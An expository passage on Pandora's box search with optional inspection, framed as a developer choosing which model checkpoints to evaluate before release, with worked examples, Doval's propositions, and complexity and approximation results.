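Optional evaluation requires a slightly broader definition, because the developer must also decide whether to evaluate the candidate it chooses or release it unexamined. Doval therefore allows each unevaluated candidate two scores, one for each action. The developer takes the action with the highest score across all candidates.

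Even this broader kind of rule fails with a single candidate. Suppose the candidate is A:

- With a fallback of 1.5, releasing A unexamined is strictly better than evaluating it, so the score for releasing A must be higher.
- With a fallback of 3, evaluating A is strictly better than releasing it unexamined, so the score for evaluating A must be higher.

A is identical in the two cases, so both scores must stay the same, and they cannot satisfy both requirements. Changing the fallback's score doesn't help, because that score can determine whether the developer chooses A but not which action the developer takes with A.

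The same argument applies to any candidate whose backup value is below its reservation value. If evaluating a candidate is too expensive to be worthwhile at any fallback, its mean works as a single score. But if that is true of every candidate, the developer evaluates none of them and picks the option with the highest mean.

Under mandatory evaluation, the developer can score candidates in advance and then ignore everything else. The proof shows only that it cannot do this when evaluation is optional. It does not rule out a simple rule that takes the fallback into account, such as the three-region rule for one candidate. With several candidates, the fallback can even change which one to evaluate first, as Chawla and colleagues show with an example in which the fallback rises from 0 to 0.5.

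### One action against two

The theory of the Gittins index explains why the extra choice causes so much trouble. It treats each candidate as a process that moves from one state to another when the decision-maker advances it. Scully and Terenin describe a box under mandatory inspection as a Markov chain, a process in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. The searcher can advance a closed box only by opening it and an open box only by taking the reward, so the searcher chooses which box to advance but not how to advance it.

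When inspection is optional, the decision-maker can either open a closed box or take it unopened. This makes the box a Markov decision process, in which the decision-maker also chooses what to do in each state. An older name for such a process is a bandit superprocess.

The proof that the Gittins index is optimal requires that, for each process taken alone, an action that is best with one fallback remains best with any worse fallback. This is always true under mandatory evaluation, because evaluation is the only way to advance a candidate and a worse fallback only makes it more attractive. Under optional evaluation it is false for A, because evaluating A is best when the fallback is 3, but releasing A without evaluating it is best when the fallback is 1.5.

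An index can still be optimal for some processes with several actions. Peter Whittle showed that an index is optimal if each state has one action that is best whenever keeping the fallback isn't. That action may depend on the candidate's own state, but not on the fallback. According to Scully and Terenin, a box with optional inspection meets this condition only when opening it is never worthwhile.

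The staged searches that Vu and colleagues study do meet Whittle's condition, even though they too can offer two actions. Suppose a developer has paused a training run whose best checkpoint so far is worth 2, and the reservation value for continuing the run is 3. The developer can keep that checkpoint or pay for the next stage. It should continue if the fallback is below 3 and leave the run alone if the fallback is above 3, so keeping the checkpoint is never the best choice. If the checkpoint were worth 3.5 instead, the developer should keep it unless the fallback was better, and should never continue the run.

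In both cases, the choice between keeping the checkpoint and continuing depends only on the run. The developer already knows what the checkpoint is worth, so changing the fallback cannot make more information about it useful. Vu and colleagues' result depends on the searcher being unable to keep a reward it has not observed, and optional evaluation removes that restriction.

### Why two cutoffs are not enough

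Ranking candidates using both cutoffs doesn't work either, and Doval gives two examples that show this even with only two candidates. In the table below, candidate D is paired with E in one example and with F in the other. The initial fallback is 0.

| | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible values (probability) | 0 (0.1), 2 (0.2), 10 (0.7) | 0 (0.3), 2 (0.2), 10 (0.5) | 0 (5/19), 9 (14/19) |
| Evaluation cost | 1 | 1 | 14/19 |
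| Mean value | 7.4 | 5.4 | 6.63 |
| Backup value | 4.67 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Reservation value | 8.57 | 8 | 8 |

The preprint prints F's evaluation cost as 14/9, but the stated cutoffs require 14/19.

E and F have identical cutoffs, so a rule that uses only the cutoffs must treat them identically. Yet the developer should evaluate only E when choosing between D and E, and only D when choosing between D and F. If the evaluated candidate turns out to be worth 9 or 10, the developer releases it. Otherwise, it releases the other candidate without evaluating it.

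| Candidates available | Expected payoff from evaluating D first | Expected payoff from evaluating its rival first |
|---|---|---|
| D and E | 7.62 | 7.70 |
| D and F | 7.99 | 7.84 |

The result for D and E is surprising because D looks better than E. It costs the same to evaluate, but it is more likely to be worth 10, is less likely to be worthless, and has higher cutoffs. But these advantages also make D the better candidate to release without evaluating it, and evaluating E first keeps that option open.

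The cutoffs measure how much is at stake in this trade-off, but they don't measure how often each side of it matters. Let *p* be the probability that D is worth 10, and let *q* be the probability that its rival has its highest value. In these examples, the expected payoff from evaluating D first minus the expected payoff from evaluating its rival first is

*pq*(*s*_D − *s*) − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)(*b*_D − *b*),

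where *s* and *b* without subscripts are the rival's cutoffs.

This follows from the adjusted values, which for each of these candidates are *s* after a good result and *b* after a poor one. If both candidates are good, the developer does better by evaluating D, which has the higher reservation value. If both are poor, it does better by evaluating the rival and releasing D without evaluating it, because D has the higher backup value. If only one is good, the order of evaluation makes no difference after evaluation costs, which the adjusted values already include.

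Whether D faces E or F, the reservation values differ by 0.571 and the backup values by 1.867. With E, *p* is 0.7 and *q* is 0.5, so the formula gives 0.200 − 0.280 = −0.080. F is more likely than E to be good, so *q* rises to about 0.737 and the developer needs a backup less often. The formula then gives 0.295 − 0.147, or about 0.147.

D and E also show where the optimality proof for the Gittins index fails. For each candidate, the proof treats all the others as a single fallback of uncertain value. For D, that fallback is E's adjusted value, which is equally likely to be 2.8 or 8. If it is 2.8, the developer should release D without evaluating it, for an expected payoff of 7.4. If it is 8, the developer should evaluate D, for an expected payoff of 8.4.

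The average of the two, 7.9, is an upper limit on the payoff of any plan. To reach it, the developer would have to know which fallback it faced before deciding what to do with D. Without that knowledge, it expects 7.4 if it releases D unexamined and 7.62 if it evaluates D. The best plan is to evaluate E first, which yields 7.70, still 0.20 below the limit.

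## Worked cases where the best order reverses, and conditions where it survives

Suppose A and B are the only candidates, the fallback is worth 0 and evaluation is optional. The developer has three plans worth comparing:

| Plan | Average value of the released model | Average evaluation cost | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release A unexamined | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Evaluate A first | 3 | 0.4375 | 2.5625 |
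| Evaluate B first | 3 | 0.375 | 2.625 |

The developer should evaluate A first if evaluation is mandatory, because A's reservation value is 4 and B's is 2.5, but should evaluate B first if evaluation is optional.

If the developer evaluates A first, it stops when A is worth 5 and goes on to evaluate B when A is worth 1 or 2, so it runs both evaluations three-quarters of the time. If it evaluates B first and finds a value of 3, it then evaluates A, which might be worth 5. If B is worth 0, the developer releases A without evaluating it, because A is always worth at least 1, and saves the 0.25 that evaluating A would have cost. When it starts with B, it therefore runs both evaluations only half the time.

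Both plans end with the better of the two models, so they differ only in evaluation costs. Under mandatory evaluation, a developer that started with B would always have to evaluate A as well, and its expected payoff would fall to 2.5.

If the developer evaluates A first, it can no longer save A's evaluation cost. In a 2014 draft of her paper, Doval describes inspecting a box as losing the option to take it uninspected. A is the better candidate both to evaluate and to release unexamined, but the developer can't do both.

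A is an extreme case because it can never be worse than B's poor result. Doval gives another example, in which both candidates can be worthless and each evaluation costs 0.1. The steadier candidate has an 80% chance of being worth 1 and a 10% chance of being worth 5. The riskier one has a 55% chance of being worth 0.5 and a 25% chance of being worth 4.3. The steadier candidate has the higher reservation value, 4 against 3.9, but the developer earns more on average by starting with the riskier one, 1.95 against 1.915. If the riskier candidate gives a poor result, the developer releases the steadier one without evaluating it, despite a 10% chance that it is worthless.

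### When the next evaluation depends on the last result

With C available as well, the developer should evaluate C first. C has the highest reservation value, 5, and the lowest backup value, so the developer gives up little by not keeping it in reserve. The table shows the most the developer can earn from each first step:

| First step | Best continuation | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate C | depends on C's value | 2.754 |
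| Evaluate B | C next, then evaluate A if B is worth 3 or release it unexamined if B is worth 0, unless C is worth 10 | 2.731 |
| Evaluate A | C next, then B, unless a result is good enough to stop | 2.700 |
| Release A unexamined | none | 2.500 |

If C is worth 10, the developer releases it. Otherwise it has to choose between A and B with a fallback of 0 or 1.8, and the better choice depends on which:

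| C's value | Expected payoff from evaluating A next | Expected payoff from evaluating B next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5625 | 2.625 |
| 1.8 | 2.6625 | 2.625 |

These payoffs leave out the 0.25 already spent on C.

A developer that evaluates A first skips evaluating B when A is worth 5. This happens a quarter of the time and saves 0.25, an average saving of 0.0625, whichever fallback the developer has. A developer that evaluates B first skips evaluating A when B is worth 0, which happens half the time. With a fallback of 0, skipping A saves the full 0.25, an average saving of 0.125, so the developer should evaluate B first.

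If the fallback C is worth 1.8, releasing A without evaluating it is risky, because A has a one-in-four chance of being worth only 1, or 0.8 less than C. The average loss is 0.2, which reduces the saving from skipping A's evaluation to 0.05. Evaluating B first achieves this saving only when B is worth 0, which happens half the time. The average saving is therefore only 0.025, so A should go first.

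The two orders are equally good when C's middle value is 1.5, the value in Doval's 2017 preprint. Both continuations then earn 2.625, so a developer that always evaluated C, then B, then considered A would do as well as one that adapted. Beyhaghi and Kleinberg cite the example to show that the best order can depend on earlier results. The adaptive order is strictly better when the value is 1.8, but at 1.5 it is only one of several best plans. Doval revised the paper again in December 2017, before the *Journal of Economic Theory* published it, so the published table may differ.

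Adapting the order gains little in this example, since the fixed order C, B, A earns only about 0.011 less than the best plan, at 2.744. Being free to release A without evaluating it adds about 0.042, raising what the developer can earn from 2.713 under mandatory evaluation to 2.754. Beyhaghi and Cai report in their survey that there is always a best plan with a similar form, which follows one fixed order and switches to another at most once.

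### A good enough fallback restores Pandora's rule

The switch from B to A suggests that a better fallback favors Pandora's order. Doval proves (Proposition 1) that once the fallback is at least as high as the backup value of every unevaluated candidate, Pandora's rule is optimal from then on.

For a single candidate, this follows from the definition of the backup value. Doval extends the result to any number of candidates by induction. She shows that if the fallback is below the highest reservation value, evaluating the candidate with that value and then stopping is at least as good as releasing any candidate unexamined. The ordering problem is then the same as Weitzman's. The condition continues to hold as evaluation proceeds, because the fallback never gets worse and the set of unevaluated candidates only shrinks.

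Among A, B and C, A has the highest backup value, 2. If the developer's current model were worth at least 2, the developer could follow Pandora's rule from the start, even with the option of releasing a candidate unexamined. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since Pandora's order is already best for A and B when the current model is worth 1.8.

A developer can check the condition without calculating any backup values. For each candidate, it estimates the expected loss that an evaluation would prevent if the current model were the fallback. Pandora's rule applies if every candidate's expected loss is at least its evaluation cost. For instance, a 1% chance that a candidate is worse than the current model by 30 gives an expected loss of at least 0.3, so a candidate with an evaluation cost of 0.25 meets the condition.

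This condition is plausible for a developer that already offers a good model and whose candidates have a small chance of failing badly. It is less plausible for a first release, where the fallback may be to release nothing, or for a minor update with little downside and an expensive evaluation. It also depends on the developer assigning a realistic probability to bad outcomes. If the developer leaves out a rare failure, it will calculate too high a backup value and may release a candidate it should have evaluated first.

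### What must hold before releasing a candidate unexamined

Doval's Proposition 2 covers cases in which the fallback is below at least one backup value. She proves that releasing a candidate *m* unexamined can then be the best next step only if two conditions hold:

- *m*'s mean value is at least as high as every other unevaluated candidate's reservation value.
- *m*'s backup value is at least as high as the fallback and every other unevaluated candidate's mean value.

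If another candidate had a reservation value above *m*'s mean, the developer would do better to evaluate that candidate while keeping *m* in reserve. If the fallback or another candidate's mean exceeded *m*'s backup value, the developer would do better to evaluate *m*, because it would have a good alternative if *m* did badly. Together, the conditions imply that *m* has the highest mean, reservation value and backup value of all the unevaluated candidates.

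When A, B and C are all available, the developer should not release A at once, because C's reservation value of 5 is well above A's mean of 2.5. Without C, A meets both conditions, since its mean equals B's reservation value and its backup value of 2 is above B's mean of 1.5. But evaluating B first has an expected payoff of 2.625, compared with 2.5 for releasing A at once, so the conditions are necessary but not sufficient.

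The conditions leave out the value of deciding what to do with A after seeing B. If the developer evaluated B and then released either B or A, without evaluating A, it would earn −0.25 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 2.5 = 2.5, the same as releasing A immediately. But if B is worth 3, the developer can also evaluate A, which raises its expected payoff from that point from 3 to 3.25. B is worth 3 half the time, so this option adds 0.125 to the plan's expected payoff.

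In Weitzman's problem, where evaluation is mandatory, the developer can consider each remaining candidate on its own and stop if none is worth evaluating. This shortcut also fails when evaluation is optional. With a fallback of 0, the developer should release either A or B unexamined if it is the only candidate, but should evaluate B if both are available.

A developer that wants to skip an evaluation therefore needs a candidate so far ahead that even an unusually good result for a rival would add little. Checkpoints saved late in the same training run are unlikely to meet this condition if their expected values are close and each is uncertain. A finished model could meet it if its rivals are early checkpoints kept only as backups.

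### The only reason to leave Pandora's order

In Proposition 3, Doval considers a developer that evaluates another candidate before the one with the highest reservation value. She proves that this is a mistake if the developer would evaluate the top candidate next whenever the first result is at or below the top candidate's reservation value.

The proof swaps the order of the two evaluations. If neither result is good enough to end the search, the developer evaluates both candidates whichever comes first, and can then continue in the same way. The order matters only when a result ends the search early, and Weitzman's argument then favours starting with the candidate that has the higher reservation value.

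Departing from Pandora's order can therefore help only if, after some results, the developer will not evaluate the top candidate next. It may release that candidate without evaluating it, as it does with A when B is worth 0, or it may skip it again and evaluate a different one. In both cases, the developer leaves the top candidate unevaluated because it is useful as a backup.

Under this model's assumptions, a developer has no reason to start with a candidate that has a lower reservation value if company policy or a regulator requires it to evaluate the most promising candidate before release, and it plans to do so unless another candidate turns out to be exceptional.

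### Simple candidates can still require an adaptive order

A has three possible values and so does C, which might suggest that complicated distributions are to blame for the adaptive order. Chawla and colleagues showed in July 2026 that the best order can depend on an earlier result even when every candidate has only two possible values:

| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
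| Value if good (probability) | 1 (0.25) | 2 (0.25) | 0.5 (0.50) |
| Value if poor | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Evaluation cost | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Reservation value | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Backup value | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0 |

Candidate 3 costs nothing to evaluate, so the developer starts there. If candidate 3 is worth 0, evaluating candidate 1 next earns 0.525 on average, compared with 0.4375 for evaluating candidate 2 and 0.5 for releasing candidate 2 unexamined. If candidate 3 is worth 0.5, evaluating candidate 2 next earns 0.644 on average, compared with 0.619 for evaluating candidate 1.

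Doval's first proposition explains the second case. A fallback of 0.5 is above both remaining backup values, so Pandora's rule applies and the developer evaluates candidate 2 first because it has the higher reservation value. With a fallback of 0, the developer prefers to keep candidate 2 as a backup while it tries the cheaper evaluation. A developer could face a similar choice if a free public benchmark settled one candidate's value and two others still needed tests with different costs.

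The cost of evaluating rivals can also affect whether a developer evaluates the favourite. In the earlier example from Chawla and colleagues of a favourite and nine long shots, consider the case where evaluating the favourite costs between 0.5 and 5. If the developer can evaluate the long shots for free, it sometimes evaluates the favourite too. If it cannot evaluate them, it always releases the favourite without evaluating it. When evaluating the favourite costs less than 0.5, being able to evaluate the long shots for free makes the developer less likely to evaluate the favourite.

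A developer may therefore start skipping evaluations of its favourite model because testing the alternatives has become more expensive, even if the cost of evaluating the favourite has not changed.

### When ranking survives for all but the last candidate

In her Theorem 1, Doval gives a condition under which Pandora's order remains optimal whatever the fallback. The developer considers each pair of candidates as if they were the only two and there were no fallback. If evaluating the one with the higher reservation value first is always at least as good as starting with the other or releasing the first unexamined, the following plan is optimal:

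- While two or more candidates remain, follow Pandora's rule.
- When only one remains, use the three-region rule for a single candidate, which may mean releasing it unexamined.

The developer can write down the order in advance, but it won't know whether it will evaluate the last candidate until it gets there. A and B fail the condition because starting with B is better.

Checking every pair takes work, so Doval looks for simpler conditions. In the clearest one, she proves that the plan is optimal if the intervals between each candidate's backup value and its reservation value are nested, which means that for any two candidates, one interval lies inside the other. The candidate with the highest reservation value then has the lowest backup value. That makes it the worst one to release unexamined, so the developer loses nothing by evaluating it first. The economist Peter Postl had discussed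 a version with two boxes and equal costs, and Doval showed that the result holds without either restriction.

Nested intervals arise when all evaluations cost the same and, for any two candidates, the value of one is a mean-preserving spread of the other's. A mean-preserving spread adds noise without changing the average. This makes both very good and very bad outcomes more likely, so it raises the reservation value and lowers the backup value.

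For example, suppose the developer must choose between A and a gamble that has a one-in-four chance of being worth 10 and is otherwise worth nothing. Both have a mean of 2.5 and cost 0.25 to evaluate. A's interval runs from 2 to 4, and the gamble's runs from about 0.33 to 9. The developer should evaluate the gamble first and, if it is worth nothing, release A without evaluating it. This plan earns 4.125 on average, compared with 3.875 if the developer starts with A.

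Equal costs are a reasonable assumption for checkpoints of one model, because running the same tests on models of the same size should cost about the same. Equal means are much less likely, since training is supposed to make later checkpoints better, but nested intervals don't require them. If each candidate's value is distributed symmetrically around its mean *μ*, its two cutoffs are *μ* − *d* and *μ* + *d* for some distance *d*. Two candidates' intervals are then nested if their means differ by no more than their values of *d* do.

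Suppose two candidates have normally distributed values with standard deviations of 1 and 2, and each costs 0.1 to evaluate. Then *d* is about 0.9 for the first and 2.5 for the second, and the intervals are nested as long as the means differ by no more than about 1.6. This condition might hold when a developer compares a checkpoint from a familiar training method with one from an experimental method. It probably would not hold for two neighbouring checkpoints from the same run, because the developer is likely to be about equally uncertain about both.

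### Candidates that differ only in their average value

Doval's result for symmetric distributions fits neighbouring checkpoints better. She assumes that all evaluations cost the same and that the candidates' values have symmetric distributions that differ only in their means. For instance, the developer might expect one checkpoint to be better than another but be equally uncertain about both.

In this case *d* is the same for every candidate, so the candidate with the highest mean has both the highest reservation value, which favours evaluating it first, and the highest backup value, which favours keeping it in reserve. Doval proves that with two candidates and no fallback, these advantages cancel exactly, so the two orders are equally good. A fallback that is useful when both candidates turn out badly makes the backup less important and favours Pandora's order.

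The result needs an extra condition to ensure that the developer evaluates at least one candidate. For every pair, the stronger candidate's mean must be no higher than the other's reservation value, or the stronger candidate's backup value must be no higher than the other's mean. With a common *d*, each of these holds exactly when the means differ by at most *d*. If they differ by more, the developer may do better to release the stronger candidate without evaluating it.

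When the condition holds, the developer can evaluate candidates in order of mean value. Because the costs are equal, this is also the order of expected value per unit of cost, so the ranking that failed for A, B and C works here.

The assumption of symmetry is important. Consider two candidates that each have a good and a bad outcome 10 apart, with the stronger candidate worth 0.5 more than the weaker one in both cases. The weaker candidate is worth 0 or 10, each evaluation costs 1 and the fallback is 0. The best order depends on how likely the good outcomes are:

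| Chance of a good outcome | Expected payoff from evaluating the stronger candidate first | Expected payoff from evaluating the weaker candidate first |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 9.0 | 8.7 |
| 50% | 6.75 | 6.75 |
| 20% | 2.7 | 3.0 |

The trade-off is the same as for D and E. If good outcomes are common, evaluating the stronger candidate is more beneficial than keeping it in reserve, so Pandora's order survives. The order reverses if good outcomes are rare.

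Checkpoints from a mature training process may be closer to the 80% case, since each would probably perform about as expected, with a small chance of a serious regression. Speculative training changes, most of which fail, would be closer to the 20% case, and the developer should be more careful about using up its best backup.

### High prizes with low odds

Doval's Theorem 2 gives a complete solution when each candidate has two possible values, the lower value is the same for all candidates, and all cost the same to evaluate. The higher value and its probability can differ between candidates. The following example changes one probability in a three-box case from her preprint. Each evaluation costs 1, and the fallback and the lower value are both 0.

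| | G | H | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value if good | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Probability of being good | 0.75 | 0.42 | 2/7 |
| Mean value | 5.25 | 3.36 | 2.57 |
| Reservation value | 5.67 | 5.62 | 5.50 |
| Backup value | 4.00 | 1.72 | 1.40 |

The preprint gives H a probability of 0.5 and lists the reservation values in descending order from G to K. But at 0.5, H's reservation value is 6, higher than G's. Lowering the probability to 0.42 restores the order Doval intended.

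Suppose first that only G and K are available. G has the higher reservation value, but evaluating K first earns 5.32 on average, compared with 5.25 for releasing G unexamined and 4.89 for evaluating G first. In either order, the developer evaluates only one candidate, releases it if it is good, and otherwise releases the other unexamined.

The order therefore matters only when both are good, which happens about 21% of the time. In that case, a developer that started with K releases a model worth 9, while one that started with G releases a model worth 7. Doval calls candidates like K "stretch" boxes, a term she takes from Hector Chade and Lones Smith's work on how students choose where to apply to college. Stretch boxes have a high prize but a low expected value, and the developer evaluates them first so that it does not overlook them when they succeed.

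K is worth evaluating only because its reservation value, 5.5, is higher than G's mean, 5.25. In effect, the developer treats G as a fallback worth 5.25 and applies Pandora's rule to the others. With all three candidates, it evaluates H, then K if H fails, and releases G unexamined if both fail. This plan earns 5.45 on average, compared with 5.24 for the best plan that starts with G. The developer passes over G twice, which is the second possibility allowed by Doval's Proposition 3.

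If the candidates with higher reservation values also have higher top values, there are no stretch candidates and the developer never needs to leave Pandora's order. But it may still release a candidate unexamined while several others remain. It should do so if the candidate's backup value is more than the developer could expect from the others if that candidate failed. If the backup value is less, the developer should evaluate the candidate.

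For example, suppose a candidate has an 80% chance of being worth 10 and costs 1 to evaluate. Its backup value is 5, so if no other candidate has a reservation value above 5, the developer should release it immediately, however many others there are.

Even in this restricted setting, the cutoffs are not enough for every decision, because the developer also has to calculate what it can expect from continuing. Doval shows that this calculation requires at most 4*N* numbers for *N* candidates, far fewer than working backwards through every possible set. The order is also fixed in advance, because any success ends the search and the developer therefore continues only if every candidate so far has failed. The only reason this result does not apply to Chawla and colleagues' three candidates is that their evaluation costs differ.

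Two possible values are a reasonable approximation when each candidate either meets all of a developer's release requirements or fails. Assuming that every candidate has the same lower value is harder to justify. Under optional evaluation, the lower value is what the developer gets from releasing an unexamined model that would have failed, and one failure may be a minor annoyance while another does serious harm. A developer can ignore that difference only if every model it releases has passed evaluation.

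The reversal also requires the developer's fallback, its current model, to be fairly poor. G has the highest backup value in the example, at 4. If the current model is worth at least 4, Pandora's rule applies again and the developer should start with G.

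## How hard the best plan is to compute, and what simple plans lose

When evaluation is optional, the best plan for A, B and C starts with C and uses C's value to choose between B and A. Even with more candidates, there is always a best plan with a short description, although a plan that branches after every result could take an enormous table to write down.

Part of this result comes from radio engineering. In *Information Acquisition and Exploitation in Multichannel Wireless Networks*, Guha, Munagala and Sarkar (2008) studied a transmitter that can test the quality of several channels, at a cost, but can also send on an untested one. They proved that there is always a best plan in which only one particular channel could ever be used untested. According to *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (Fu, Li and Liu, 2022), the paper was long little known among computer scientists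 working on Pandora's problem. Fu, Li and Liu extended the result, and Beyhaghi and Cai (2023) did so independently in *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection: Optimal Structure and a PTAS*.

### One list and one switch

Both groups proved that some best plan has the following form:

- The developer fixes an ordered list of candidates in advance. The last one on the list is the reserve, the only candidate it might release unexamined.
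- It works down the list, evaluating each candidate, as long as its best option so far is no better than a threshold for that step. If it reaches the reserve this way, it releases the reserve unexamined.
- Once its best option exceeds the threshold, it switches to Pandora's rule for all the remaining candidates, including the reserve, and never switches back.

If the list is empty, the plan is simply Pandora's rule. If it contains only the reserve, the developer releases that candidate immediately.

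For A, B and C, the list is C, B, A, which makes A the reserve:

| Next on the list | Switch to Pandora's rule if the best option is worth more than | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| C | 1.5 | evaluate C |
| B | 1.5 | evaluate B |
| A | 2 | release A unexamined |

These thresholds reproduce the best plan found earlier. The developer switches if C is worth 1.8 or 10, or if B is worth 3, and otherwise releases A without examining it.

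Each threshold is the fallback at which Pandora's rule does as well as continuing down the list. With only A left, continuing means releasing A, which is worth 2.5 on average. Pandora's rule averages 2 + 0.25*y* for a fallback *y* between 1 and 2, so the threshold is 2, which is A's backup value. With A and B left, continuing averages 2.625 and Pandora's rule averages 2.4375 + 0.125*y*, so the threshold is 1.5.

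Doval's condition guarantees that Pandora's rule is best from the start if the developer's current model is worth at least 2. The threshold for the first step improves on this, since a current model worth more than 1.5 is enough for these candidates.

### Why one switch is enough

The proof relies on the fact that if a best plan has any chance of ending with an unexamined release, making the fallback worse does not reduce the plan's expected payoff. For example, with A and B left, the best expected payoff is 2.625 for every fallback from 0 to 1.5.

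Beyhaghi and Cai prove this by induction on the number of candidates. If the plan releases a candidate immediately, it never uses the fallback. Otherwise, it first evaluates a candidate. If the result is poor, the plan may still end by releasing a candidate it hasn't evaluated, and by the induction hypothesis the fallback makes no difference from then on. If the result is good, the candidate just evaluated becomes the new fallback, so the old one's value no longer matters.

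Every set of unevaluated candidates therefore has a threshold for the value of the developer's fallback. Below the threshold, the developer can act as if the fallback were worth 0, so it can fix the list in advance. Above it, under any best plan the developer evaluates a candidate before releasing it, so Pandora's rule is best, as it is when evaluation is mandatory.

In the notation used earlier, *V*(*S*, *y*) is the expected payoff of the best plan for a set of candidates *S* and a fallback *y*. Write *W*(*S*, *y*) for the expected payoff of Pandora's rule. The theorem implies that

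*V*(*S*, *y*) = the larger of *V*(*S*, 0) and *W*(*S*, *y*).

*W* is easy to compute from capped values, so the developer only has to compute one other number, *V*(*S*, 0), for each set *S* of candidates. With twenty candidates there are about a million such numbers, which an ordinary computer can handle, but with fifty there are more than 10¹⁵. A developer with ten or twenty serious candidates can therefore find the best plan exactly, even though the general problem is hard.

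### What makes the problem hard

The work doubles with every extra candidate. Computer scientists usually call a method efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Fu and colleagues proved that finding the best plan is NP-hard, which is strong evidence that no polynomial-time method exists.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proof of a "yes" answer in polynomial time, even if finding the proof takes far longer. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has such a method.

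Fu and colleagues' proof starts from Partition, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with the same sum. The list 2, 3, 4, 5 can, because 2 + 5 = 3 + 4. The proof converts any such list into a set of candidates whose best order of evaluation shows whether the list can be split.

Each candidate is worth 0, ½ or 1, with a mean below ½ and a reservation value of at least ½. These restrictions settle everything about the best plan except the order:

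- If a candidate is worth 1, the developer releases it, because nothing can be better.
- If a candidate is worth ½, the developer switches to Pandora's rule, because it now has something better than the mean of any unexamined candidate.
- If all the candidates but one are worth 0, the developer releases the last one unexamined.

A list of *n* numbers becomes *n* + 2 candidates. One of the two extras is costly to evaluate and has the highest reservation value. Releasing it without evaluating it saves so much that the best plan keeps it as the reserve. The other extra is almost certain to be worth ½ and acts as a divider. Each remaining candidate represents one number, and its chances of being worth ½ or 1 are proportional to that number.

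The developer evaluates candidates ahead of the divider before the reserve. The divider then almost always triggers the switch to Pandora's rule, under which the reserve comes next, so candidates behind the divider usually come after the reserve.

The divider's low reservation value favours a late position, but its high chance of being worth ½ favours an early one, since the developer then reaches the reserve sooner. Fu and colleagues choose the probabilities and costs so that the best position has half of the total ahead of the divider and half behind. If an equal split exists, the best order produces it, so anyone who could always find the best order could also solve Partition.

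The proof depends on distinguishing between plans that are almost equally good. For a list of ten numbers, an order that splits the total equally can have an advantage of less than 10⁻⁴⁸ over one that narrowly misses an equal split. The result therefore shows that finding the exact best plan is hard, but it doesn't show that coming close is hard.

The structure theorem also limits how hard the problem can be. In 2019, Beyhaghi and Kleinberg showed only that it is in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. PSPACE contains NP and may contain much harder problems. But given a proposed list, a computer can work backwards through it to find the thresholds and the expected payoff in polynomial time. Deciding whether some plan earns at least a given amount is therefore in NP, and because it is also NP-hard, it is NP-complete.

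The proof depends on the middle value of ½. If every candidate has the same two possible values, finding one with the higher value ends the search, and an algorithm by Guha and colleagues finds the best plan in roughly the time it takes to sort a list, even when evaluation costs differ.

Testing candidates in groups makes the problem harder. In *Batched Pandora's Box*, Dughmi, Kalayci and colleagues (2026) study searches where each batch has a limited size and a set-up cost, and all its results arrive together. They prove that even approximating the best payoff is NP-hard in this setting. They obtain guarantees only by comparing plans on both rewards and set-up costs.

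### Getting arbitrarily close

For a developer who evaluates candidates one at a time, Fu and colleagues, and separately Beyhaghi and Cai, provide a polynomial-time approximation scheme (PTAS). The developer chooses any tolerance ε above 0, such as 0.1 for 10%, and the scheme finds a plan that earns at least 1 − ε times the best expected payoff.

Both schemes adapt an earlier method for searches that can be in only a few states. They round the candidates' values so that only a few fallbacks are possible. While the fallback stays the same, the order of evaluation makes little difference, so the method can group evaluations into blocks and search over the blocks.

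Very large but unlikely values are harder to round without distorting the payoff. Fu and colleagues use the exact value to calculate the developer's gain from finding one, and round it only afterwards, when it serves as the fallback for the rest of the search.

The running time is polynomial for any fixed tolerance ε, but the exponent can be enormous. The method that Fu and colleagues build on takes *n* to the power 2^O(ε⁻³) steps. For a tolerance of 10%, ε⁻³ is 1,000, so if the unstated constant in the formula is 1, the exponent is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with 302 digits. The scheme would be useless even for ten candidates, a problem that a computer can solve exactly in an instant. Its importance is theoretical, because it proves that efficient methods can get arbitrarily close to the best payoff.

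### Always evaluating or never evaluating

Beyhaghi and Kleinberg consider two much simpler plans. The developer can follow Pandora's rule, and so never release a candidate unexamined, or immediately release the candidate with the highest mean. The better of these two plans always earns at least half of the best possible payoff.

The best plan's expected payoff has two parts. The first is what it earns from evaluated candidates, minus all evaluation costs, and the second is what it earns from unexamined releases. The first part can't exceed the payoff of Pandora's rule, because a developer under mandatory evaluation could earn that much by copying the plan and keeping its fallback whenever the plan calls for an unexamined release. The second part can't exceed the highest mean. The best payoff is therefore at most the sum of the two simple plans' payoffs, so the better of them earns at least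 half.

Some cases come very close to this limit. Suppose one candidate has a 1% chance of being worth 100, is otherwise worthless, and costs nothing to evaluate. A second is certain to be worth 1 but costs 1 to evaluate. A developer following Pandora's rule earns 1 on average, because evaluating the second candidate costs as much as that candidate is worth. Releasing either candidate without evaluating it also earns 1 on average. But a developer that evaluates the first candidate, and releases the second without evaluating it if the first proves worthless, earns 1.99 on average.

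### Committing to a reserve

The plan that earns 1.99 is a committing policy. The developer chooses one candidate in advance that it will never evaluate but may still release. It treats that candidate as a fallback worth its mean and applies Pandora's rule to the others. Pandora's rule also counts as a committing policy, with no such fallback.

There is no reason to reserve two candidates, because the developer would never release the one with the lower mean. With *n* candidates, it therefore has only *n* + 1 policies to compare, and it can calculate the payoff of each from capped values. Fisch and colleagues' routing system uses policies of this kind. For A, B and C, there are four:

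| Reserve | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| none (Pandora's rule) | 2.713 |
| A | 2.625 |
| B | 2.528 |
| C | 2.564 |

The best plan of any kind earns 2.754, so the best committing policy earns about 98.5% of that.

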